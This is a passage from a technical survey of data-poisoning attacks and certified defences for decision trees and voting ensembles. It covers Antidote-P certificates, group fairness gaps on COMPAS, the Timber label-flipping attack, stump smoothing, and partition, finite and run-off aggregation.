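| COMPAS | Flipped labels | 71.5% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| COMPAS | Flipped labels, one group | 81.9% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Drug Consumption | Missing rows | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| Drug Consumption | Flipped labels | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |

Flips are no more harmful than missing rows when changes are counted by symmetric difference, though they look worse at equal percentages. Meyer and colleagues point out that a flip counts as two changes on this measure, so 0.1% of flips should be compared with 0.2% of missing rows. The certified shares are then 72.9% for flips and 72.8% for missing rows on Adult Income, and 71.5% and 52.9% on COMPAS.

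The same percentage also represents very different numbers of rows in different datasets. A budget of 0.1% is about 33 rows in Adult Income but about one in Drug Consumption. With a single split, all test inputs with the same answers to the possible questions get the same result, so certification rates can fall in large steps. This probably explains why the rate for flips on Drug Consumption falls from 85.1% at a budget of 0.7% to 7.1% at 1%.

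Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the best first split separates the classes. That split's score per row is 0.30 on Adult Income, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.45 on COMPAS, where 0.5 is the worst possible. The classes are easier to separate in the black-and-white MNIST images of 1s and 7s, where Antidote-P still certified 38% of predictions at depth 2 against flips of 1% of the labels.

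On Adult Income, the proofs need much more time and memory as more labels are in doubt. With 0.1% of the labels in doubt, the proof for one prediction took 0.6 seconds. With 0.4%, it took 810 seconds and 9.7 GB of memory, and with 0.6% it took 5,200 seconds and 60 GB. Proofs on the other datasets typically took less than 0.1 seconds per prediction. The features in Adult Income have 22,100 distinct values, compared with 219 in Drug Consumption and 53 in COMPAS, and each value adds a possible split.

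Deeper trees are harder to certify because each split leaves less training data on the input's path, and all the allowed changes could be in that smaller part. When up to 0.1% of the labels may have been flipped, the share of Drug Consumption inputs certified was 94.5% with one level of splits, 83.8% with two and 8.5% with three.

### Different rates for different groups

When 0.4% of the COMPAS labels could be wrong, Antidote-P certified 50.4% of the predictions for White women, 38.8% for White men and none for Black people. According to Meyer and colleagues, the same question is the best first split for every group, but it separates the classes better among White women than among Black people (scores of 0.41 and 0.46 per row, where lower is better).

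The exact zero suggests a further reason, which is that race itself was among the splits that might have been best. A one-split tree treats two people alike if they give the same answers to every possible question. If race was not one of those questions, any Black defendant who shared the relevant answers of a certified White defendant would also have been certified. Race must therefore have been one of them, unless no Black defendant shared those answers.

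To check whether the gap came from the data or from the loose bounds, Meyer and colleagues flipped random sets of labels and retrained the tree. With 3% of the labels flipped, they found a different prediction for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. The test covered only 100 people, so the figures for each group are rough, but the gap is in the same direction as in the certificates.

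The gap also depends on the bias model. If only the positive labels of Black people may be wrong, because of over-policing, about half the predictions in every group are certifiable at a budget of 0.4%. From 1.1% upwards, the certifiable share is 32.9% for White people and zero for Black people. If instead only the negative labels of White people may be wrong, because of under-policing, the gap almost disappears and Black men have the highest rate. Both models describe unequal policing, so reporting only one could mislead readers. On Adult Income the differences are much smaller, and the rate for Black men is about five points lower than for other groups.

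### Timber chooses which labels to flip

A failed proof of robustness doesn't show that an attack exists, so we need actual attacks to learn how vulnerable trees are. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they describe as the first attack designed for decision trees in which the attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm. The attacker can flip up to k labels to lower the model's overall accuracy.

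Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so a greedy attacker flips one label at a time. In each round, the attacker retrains the tree for each possible flip and keeps the flip that does the most damage. With 5,000 rows and 500 flips, this still means training up to 2.5 million trees.

Timber makes the same choices with less retraining. The split at the top of the tree depends on all the rows, so a single flip rarely changes it, and most of the tree usually stays the same. Timber marks a row as "stable" at a node if flipping the row's label would leave that node's split unchanged. To test a flip, it follows the row down from the top to the first node where the row isn't stable, and retrains only the part of the tree from that node down. If that node contains 400 of the 1,000 training rows, the retraining uses only those 400.

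Finding the stable rows is quick because a split's score depends only on counts, the same property that Antidote uses. A flip changes either a positive or a negative label, on either the left or the right of the split, so there are only four cases to check. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues, a split has four positive rows and one negative on the left, and two positive and four negative on the right. It scores 0.16 on information gain, which measures how much a split reduces the disorder in the labels. Flipping a positive label on the left lowers the score to 0.05, while flipping one on the right raises it to 0.31. Flipping a negative label on the left raises it to 0.44, while flipping one on the right lowers it to 0.07. Timber does the same calculation for all competing splits and checks whether any of them would overtake the current one.

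In each round, a faster version tries the flips that need the least retraining first and stops at the first one that lowers accuracy. Both versions also work on random forests, where Timber marks the rows in each tree and measures the damage to the whole forest. They don't extend easily to gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, because a flip can affect the whole sequence.

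### Damage to forests, and two defences

Although Timber was designed for single trees, the experiments cover only random forests, with 7 to 15 trees and maximum depths of 7 to 20. The attacker flipped only positive labels, up to 10% of the training set. The table gives the results at 10%. F1 combines the share of positive rows the model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

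| Dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | F1, kNN defence | F1, bagging defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast-Cancer | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On Musk2, accuracy falls by only eight points because few rows are positive. The smaller class makes up 15% of the data, and the F1 scores are consistent only with this being the positive class. Flipping 10% of all labels therefore corrupts about two thirds of the positive training rows, which would explain why the forest stops detecting them.

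Timber needed 1 hour 41 minutes for the attack on Musk2, while ordinary greedy search exceeded the ten-hour limit. The version with early stopping took 29 minutes. On the small Breast-Cancer dataset, Timber was slightly slower than ordinary greedy search, taking 3 minutes 23 seconds compared with 2 minutes 38 seconds.

The damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker flips. Calzavara and colleagues left random flips out of their results because the flips did so little harm. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping up to 20% of the labels, presumably at random, lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.0075 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that forests' accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong.

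The kNN defence relabels a training row if enough of its nearest neighbours share another label. The bagging defence, which follows Chen and colleagues, trains 5 to 40 forests on subsets chosen by a hash function and takes a majority vote. Calzavara and colleagues tuned both defences on validation data. On average, each defence recovered about 0.15 in F1, and about the same amount remained lost. The defended model came close to its original performance only on Breast-Cancer, where a single split already reaches an F1 of 0.95.

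The bagging result on Breast-Cancer also shows that a defence can work without a proof. The attacker flipped about 45 labels, but a vote among at most 40 models can't be certified against 20 or more flips if each flip can corrupt a model.

### Where proofs stop and attacks begin

The results for Antidote-P and Timber can't be compared directly. Antidote-P certifies individual predictions of single trees with one or two levels, mostly with up to 1% of the labels in doubt. Timber lowers the average performance of much deeper forests by flipping between 1% and 10% of the labels. The two papers have no dataset in common. The closest match is the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, on which Drews and colleagues tested Antidote, but their proofs cover inserted rows, not flipped labels.

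If somebody ran both methods on the same trees, the worst-case accuracy would lie between the certified accuracy and the accuracy after Timber's attack.

The random flips on COMPAS come closest to such a test because, like the certificates, they concern individual predictions and use the same learner and data. The certified shares below come from the full test set, while the shares with a successful attack come from the sample of 100 people.

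| Labels flipped | Approximate number | Certified | Attack found | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23 | 9.3% | 4% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 46 | 3.0% | 15% | 82.0% |
| 3% | 139 | 0% | 32% | 68.0% |

For most predictions, neither the certificates nor the search shows whether flipped labels could change the result. The certificates are too cautious, for the reasons described above. The search was weak because Meyer and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of flips at each budget, whereas an attacker would choose labels on the test input's side of a split. Timber's retraining method could support a better search if it targeted one prediction instead of overall accuracy, but Calzavara and colleagues leave targeted attacks for future work.

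A targeted attack on a forest can succeed by changing a single training row. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, replaced one random training row with an exact copy of the test input that carried the wrong label. Across 30 datasets with 432 to 2,400 training rows, this changed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions. The study mainly examines a newer kind of model that reads the training table at prediction time, and includes the forest for comparison.

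The success rate follows from the default settings of common random forest software, which trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement and keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one class. The copy appears in about 63% of the samples. In those trees, the test input reaches the same leaf as its copy and gets the wrong label, so the wrong label nearly always wins the vote.

A shallow tree is much harder to attack in this way because each leaf contains many rows. On Adult Income, Antidote-P certified 72.8% of predictions with 0.1% of the rows missing and another 0.1% invented. Those certificates hold even if an attacker overwrites more than 30 rows, including with exact copies of the test input. Tree depth therefore matters at least as much as the size of the budget. Even for single trees, certificates weaken quickly with depth. Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023) note in *Differentially-Private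 Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* that four inserted rows are often enough to reduce Antidote's guarantees to zero at depth 4.

Vos and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on average accuracy, which is closer to what Timber attacks. Their learner adds randomness to its splits and labels so that one row can change the probability of any resulting tree by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. After x insertions or removals, its expected accuracy is at least $e^{-x\epsilon}$ times the clean accuracy. A flipped label counts as two changes. On the MagicTelescope dataset with ε = 0.01, the clean accuracy was 58.5%, and the guaranteed accuracy was 52.9% with 0.1% of the data poisoned and 20.1% with 1%. An ordinary tree of depth 4 had an accuracy of 78.1%, so the learner loses almost 20 percentage points on clean data, and its guarantee is still too weak to be useful at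 the budgets in Timber's experiments.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues study models whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that don't depend on the labels. The effect of each flip is then known in advance, so flipping the most influential labels first gives the smallest successful attack, which also proves that no smaller number of flips would succeed. In a tree, one flip can change a split and with it the effect of every later flip, so a greedy attack may miss the best combination. On Musk2, for example, the full version of Timber, which picked the most damaging flip in every round, reduced F1 only to 0.39, while the early-stopping version reduced it to 0.34.

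## Smoothed stumps and votes among trees

Weber and colleagues could calculate exactly how training noise affects kNN, because each noisy row affects the vote only through its own distance from the input. Trees allow a similar calculation, but only for noise on the input to be classified. As a defence against poisoned training data, "de-randomized" smoothing for trees instead means a vote among trees trained on separate parts of the data.

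### Adding up the scores of noisy stumps

A decision stump is a tree with a single split. It compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores between 0 and 1. An ensemble of stumps averages these scores and predicts class 1 if the average is above 0.5. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) add independent noise to every feature of the input and calculate exactly how often the ensemble predicts each class.

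In an example ensemble of two stumps, the first returns 0.8 if feature A is above 0 and 0.3 otherwise, and the second returns 0.9 if feature B is above 0 and 0.4 otherwise. The input has A = 1 and B = 0.5, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A then stays above 0 with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, and B with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.691.

The calculation adds one feature at a time. After feature A, the sum of the scores is 0.3 with probability 0.159 and 0.8 with probability 0.841. After feature B, the sum has three possible values.

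| Sum of scores | Features above their threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | neither | 0.049 |
| 1.2 | exactly one | 0.369 |
| 1.7 | both | 0.582 |

Class 1 wins when the sum is above 1, which happens with probability p = 0.951. With two classes, the Gaussian certificate reduces to a radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is about 1.66 here. An attacker who moves the input by less than that can't change the smoothed prediction. The plain ensemble's radius is only about 1.12, the distance to the nearest point where both features are at 0. As with kNN, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and isn't complete, since the smoothed ensemble's true radius is about 1.85.

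In general, let $P_i(t)$ be the probability that the first i features contribute a total of t. If feature i contributes the score $s_{ij}$ with probability $p_{ij}$, then

$$P_i(t)=\sum_j p_{ij}\,P_{i-1}(t-s_{ij}).$$

This is fast because different outcomes can have the same sum, as with 0.3 + 0.9 and 0.8 + 0.4 above. Five hundred stumps on different features have about 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations of outcomes, but only 50,001 possible sums if every score is a multiple of 0.01. Horváth and colleagues round the scores this way, so the result is exact for the ensemble with rounded scores.

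Stumps that use the same feature receive the same noisy value, so their scores are not independent. The method therefore merges them into one function of that feature. For example, two stumps that split feature A at 0 and at 2 become one function whose score is constant on each of three intervals. Deeper trees can replace stumps if no two trees share a feature, but trees in an ordinary random forest do share features.

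On MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6, Horváth and colleagues certified 89.6% of test images as correctly classified under any change of Euclidean norm up to 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method. The calculation took about 1.2 seconds for roughly 2,000 images and more than 500 stumps. But the defender has to train the stumps to account for the noise. On a breast-cancer dataset, the smoothed version of a normally trained ensemble classified only 26.3% of inputs correctly, while stumps fitted to the noise classified all of them correctly.

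Tables often contain categories such as occupation, to which Gaussian noise doesn't apply. For these, Horváth and colleagues calculate how far changing a category could move the total score, and shift the distribution by the largest such amounts. On Adult Income, adding the categorical features raised certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes, from 42.4% to 68.1% at a radius of 0.5. Certified accuracy fell to 53.9% if the attacker could also change one category.

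### Why noise in the training rows is harder

These certificates cover only changes to the test input, so they do not protect against a poisoned training set. The calculation takes the thresholds and scores as given, but an attacker who altered the training data may have influenced them.

If the defender adds the noise to the training rows instead, the splits become random. Suppose the learner picks a single stump, and features A and B separate the classes almost equally well. Over all draws of the noise, it splits on A 60% of the time and on B 40% of the time. It always uses exactly one of them, whereas if the two events were independent, it would use both features 24% of the time and neither 24% of the time. Whether A contributes to the prediction depends on the noise in B, so the defender can't compute the two contributions separately and add them up.

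The dependence gets worse in larger models. A tree's second split is fitted only to the rows that the first split sends to it, and in boosting each new stump depends on the earlier ones. An ensemble that fits one stump to each feature, without comparing features, would keep the stumps' contributions separate under feature noise. But label noise would connect them, since every stump is fitted to the same labels.

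A single stump is still manageable if each feature has one fixed threshold. Each noisy row falls on either side of the threshold independently of the others, so dynamic programming gives the exact distribution of the class counts, and hence of the split's score, for every feature. The defender can then calculate how often each feature has the best score. With several thresholds per feature, the calculation must track all their counts together, because they come from the same noisy values. For 50 white rows, 50 black rows and ten thresholds on one feature, a table of all possible counts would have about 6 × 10²¹ entries.

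Horváth et al. don't smooth the training of trees. Drews et al. and Meyer et al. certify tree training with intervals, and Vos et al. use a randomized learner, but none of them computes the effect of training noise exactly. A defender can still estimate this effect by sampling, as Weber et al. do with neural networks.

### One row, one part, one vote

Partition aggregation avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on how a tree chooses its splits. Levine and Feizi hash each training row to a number, divide that number by k, and use the remainder to assign the row to one of k parts. The defender trains one model on each part and predicts the label with the most votes.

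A row's hash must depend only on that row, so that changing, adding or reordering other rows never moves it to another part. Levine and Feizi hash an image by summing its pixel values. Training must also be deterministic. For neural networks, Levine and Feizi sort the rows of each part before training and fix the random seed. A tree learner needs a fixed rule for breaking ties between splits, and a fixed seed if it makes random choices.

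Inserting or deleting a row changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner a to a rival c, which lowers the margin between them by two. Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for c, and let $t_c$ be 1 if c would win a tie with a, and 0 otherwise. After ρ insertions or deletions, a still wins if $n_a-2\rho\ge n_c+t_c$ for every rival c. The certified radius is therefore

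$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-\max_{c\ne a}(n_c+t_c)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

This is the kNN vote-count formula, applied to votes from models instead of neighbours. It requires no intervals or search over splits, so deep trees are as quick to certify as shallow ones.

Suppose 51 trees vote 36 to 15 for white. The prediction is safe against ten insertions or deletions, which leave white ahead by at least 26 to 25. An eleventh could make the vote 25 to 26. Since an altered row can move to another part and affect two trees, the certificate covers only five altered rows. If the attacker can change only labels and the hash ignores them, each row stays in its part and the certificate covers ten flips.

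The radius of ten under insertion is close to exact for fully grown trees, because a mislabelled copy of the input usually changes such a tree's prediction, as in Alparslan's attack on forests. Identical copies all go to the same part, but the attacker can vary them slightly until they reach eleven different parts. The radius of five under alteration is probably too low, because an alteration changes two votes only if removing the old row also changes a tree's prediction. For a shallow tree, even the insertion radius may be far too low.

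### Covering the trigger as well

A defender can combine the two methods against backdoor attacks. Suppose the defender trains a smoothed stump ensemble on each of 51 parts of the training data, and 36 of the ensembles classify the clean input as white. The certificates of Horváth and colleagues show that 33 of those 36 would still do so after any change to the input of norm up to 0.5.

An attacker who inserts e training rows and then adds such a trigger to the input can take at most e of those 33 votes. White keeps at least 33 − e votes and black gets at most 18 + e, so white wins for e up to seven, where the worst case is 26 to 25. Within that limit, the poisoned ensemble gives the triggered input the same label that the clean ensemble gives the clean input, which partition aggregation alone doesn't guarantee. This follows directly from the two certificates, but Horváth and colleagues tested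 only changes to the input.

### Reusing each row in several trees

A poisoned row does no further damage if it reaches a tree that already votes for the rival. This doesn't improve the bound from the formula above, because with one tree per part the attacker can choose parts whose trees vote for the winner. Finite aggregation gives each row to several trees, which makes it harder for the attacker to avoid trees that already vote for the rival.

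In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, the defender splits the training set into kd small parts and trains kd models, giving each part to d of them. Each model learns from d parts, or 1/k of the data on average, as before. A poisoned row can affect d of the kd models, which is again 1/k of the votes.

The certificate computes the possible damage separately for each small part. A row in that part can lower the margin between the winner and a given rival by two for each of its d models that votes for the winner, by one for each that votes for a third label, and by zero for each that already votes for the rival. The prediction is safe against e insertions or deletions if the e largest damages add up to no more than the margin, or the margin minus one if the rival wins ties. Since no model contributes more than two, this certificate is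 never worse than the simple bound for the same votes.

With d = 4, the earlier example becomes 204 trees, which might vote 144 to 60 for white. The margin is 84, and under the simple bound each row can lower it by at most eight, so the certified radius is ten rows. If the black trees are spread out so that every small part feeds at least one of them, each row reaches at most three white trees and lowers the margin by at most six. The radius then rises to 13, or 14 if ties go to white.

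With d = 2 and two labels, there is no gain. In a vote of 72 to 30, the 30 black trees use at most 60 of the 102 small parts, so at least 42 parts each feed two white trees, far more than the attacker needs. The gain depended on d in the CIFAR-10 experiments too. With k = 50, the sharper certificate gave a larger radius for only 1.5% of test images at d = 5, but for 37.9% at d = 32. Training takes d times as much computation, because there are d times as many models of the same size.

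### A second round between the top two labels

With more than two labels, a majority vote ignores the preferences of models that voted for a losing label. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher.

Suppose 51 trees give 24 votes to white, 15 to black and 12 to grey, and white wins all ties. In an ordinary vote, white has a margin of nine and a radius of four. In a second round between white and black, ten of the twelve grey trees vote for white, so white wins by 34 to 17. An attacker has to change nine trees to reverse that result.

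The attacker can also try to eliminate white in the first round by getting both black and grey ahead of it. After seven changed votes, white has at least 17 votes and the other two share at most 34. Each would need at least 18 to get ahead of white, so white survives. With eight changes, white can fall to 16 while the others reach 17 and 18. A third option is to get grey into the second round instead of black. If ten of the black trees prefer white to grey, white also leads that contest 34 to 17, and the attacker again needs nine changes. The attack that needs the fewest changes takes eight, so the certified radius is seven, compared with four for the ordinary vote.

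For partition aggregation, Rezaei and colleagues solve the first-round problem with a small dynamic program. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead over one of two rivals by two and over the other by one, and the program finds the fewest changes that eliminate both leads. For finite aggregation, they use a looser bound that adds the two leads.

They also tested a simpler use of extra computation, in which the defender trains several networks with different random seeds on each part and averages their scores. The networks on each part cast one vote together, so a poisoned row still affects only one vote. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, counting insertions and deletions.

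| Method | Networks trained | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 16 networks per part, with run-off | 800 | 52.7% | 27.5% |

Rezaei and colleagues report much higher figures, 61.5% and 47.6%, for 32 networks per part. Going from 16 to 32 networks changed the results on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, by less than half a percentage point, so something other than the extra networks probably caused the jump on CIFAR-10.

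The run-off requires no extra training. With k = 250, training the networks for partition aggregation with a run-off took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for finite aggregation with d = 16. The run-off version also had higher certified accuracy against larger attacks. Without an attack it was sometimes slightly less accurate, because the second round includes models that may carry little information about either label.

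With trees, the score for a label would be its share of the training rows in the leaf that the input reaches. In a fully grown tree, that share is 1 for one label and 0 for the others, so a tree that votes for grey gives white and black the same score. The run-off therefore needs shallower trees with mixed leaves, or a random forest on each part, whose trees can disagree. The run-off has no effect when there are only two labels.

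### Counting the flips that each model withstands

All of these certificates assume that a single poisoned row can change a model's vote. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues dropped this assumption for label flips. Their method, EnsembleCert, first finds the fewest flips needed to make each model vote for each label, then calculates the fewest needed to change the result of the whole vote.

With two labels, the calculation only requires sorting the trees by how many flips each needs to change its vote. In the vote of 36 to 15, the attacker must change 11 white trees. Suppose six white trees change after one flip and the other thirty need at least four each. Changing eleven then takes at least 6 + 5 × 4 = 26 flips, so the prediction is safe against 25 flips instead of ten. If eleven or more white trees changed after a single flip, the guarantee would stay at ten flips, however robust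 the others were.

With more than two labels, the attacker can move a vote from the winner to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by two, or to a third label, which narrows it by only one but may take fewer flips. The attacker has to pick one outcome for every model so that the rival catches up with the fewest total flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it for each rival grows with the square of the number of models.

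Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that comparing each rival label with the original winner is enough. If a third label overtakes both during the attack, the attacker could have made that label win with no more poisoning, so the calculation for that label covers this case.

The gain is largest when the training data is split into few parts. A vote among ten models can't certify more than five flips without information about the models. Using this information, ten models trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each had a median certified radius up to 26.5% larger than the standard certificate gave for 1,000 models trained on 50 images each. These figures are for infinitely wide neural networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested ordinary networks and smoothed linear classifiers, but not trees.

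Trees would fit into the same framework. The certificate remains sound if the number of flips needed to change each model's vote is only a lower bound, and Antidote-P provides such bounds for shallow trees. If it proves that a tree's prediction withstands three flips, the attacker needs at least four to change that vote. Because the bounds are loose, some of the possible gain would be lost. Each prediction would also require one proof per tree.

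### The accuracy lost on small parts

Large radii require many parts, so each model has fewer rows to learn from. The table shows this effect in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the predictions on at least half of the test images were certified as correct.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, vote | Median radius |
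|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Voting recovers much of the lost accuracy, because the models make different mistakes. On MNIST, the vote is right 93% of the time even though the individual models are right only half the time. GTSRB has 43 kinds of sign, so doubling the number of parts leaves about nine images per sign in each part instead of eighteen. The median radius then falls from 20 to 4, even though twice as many models vote.

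*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a general limit of this kind. Under the conjecture, if the best learner needs n clean examples to be accurate, a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Dividing the data into parts of about n examples reaches this limit up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, better voting rules can improve the certified radius only by a constant factor, and larger gains require learners that need fewer examples.

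The loss of accuracy is much smaller against label flips, where every model can use features learned from all the images. On CIFAR-10, individual models trained on 50 labels each were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for models that saw only their own 50 images. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, Levine and Feizi's special version of the method was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels.

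That identical radius suggests that the unlabelled images already fell into two groups, and the labels' votes only determined which group was which. If each label had one vote, a radius of 5,952 would mean that about 95.8% of them agreed, which is close to the classifier's accuracy. Antidote-P certified far fewer predictions on these digits, even with 1% of the labels in doubt. Much of that difference must come from the learned features, which a tree could also use as inputs.

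The experiments on partition aggregation, finite aggregation and run-off election all use the same type of small neural network, so they don't show how much accuracy trees would lose. The loss probably depends on the number of training rows. Dividing the 120 training rows of Iris among 51 trees would leave each tree two or three rows for three species. Adult Income has 32,561 rows. Certifying a vote against 33 insertions or deletions under any tie rule would take at least 67 trees, and each would get about 486 rows, which may be enough for a tree with only two levels.

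The 1s and 7s of MNIST are an intermediate case. To cover 64 insertions, a budget used in Antidote's tests, a vote would need at least 129 trees whatever the tie rule, each trained on about 100 images. Certifying a prediction would only require counting the votes, and the certificate would also cover 64 deletions or 32 altered images. But the certificate would apply to the vote among small trees, while Antidote's proofs apply to a single tree trained on all 13,007 images.

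Calzavara and colleagues ran the closest experiments with trees, on votes among random forests, but they measured performance under one attack and didn't report certified radii.
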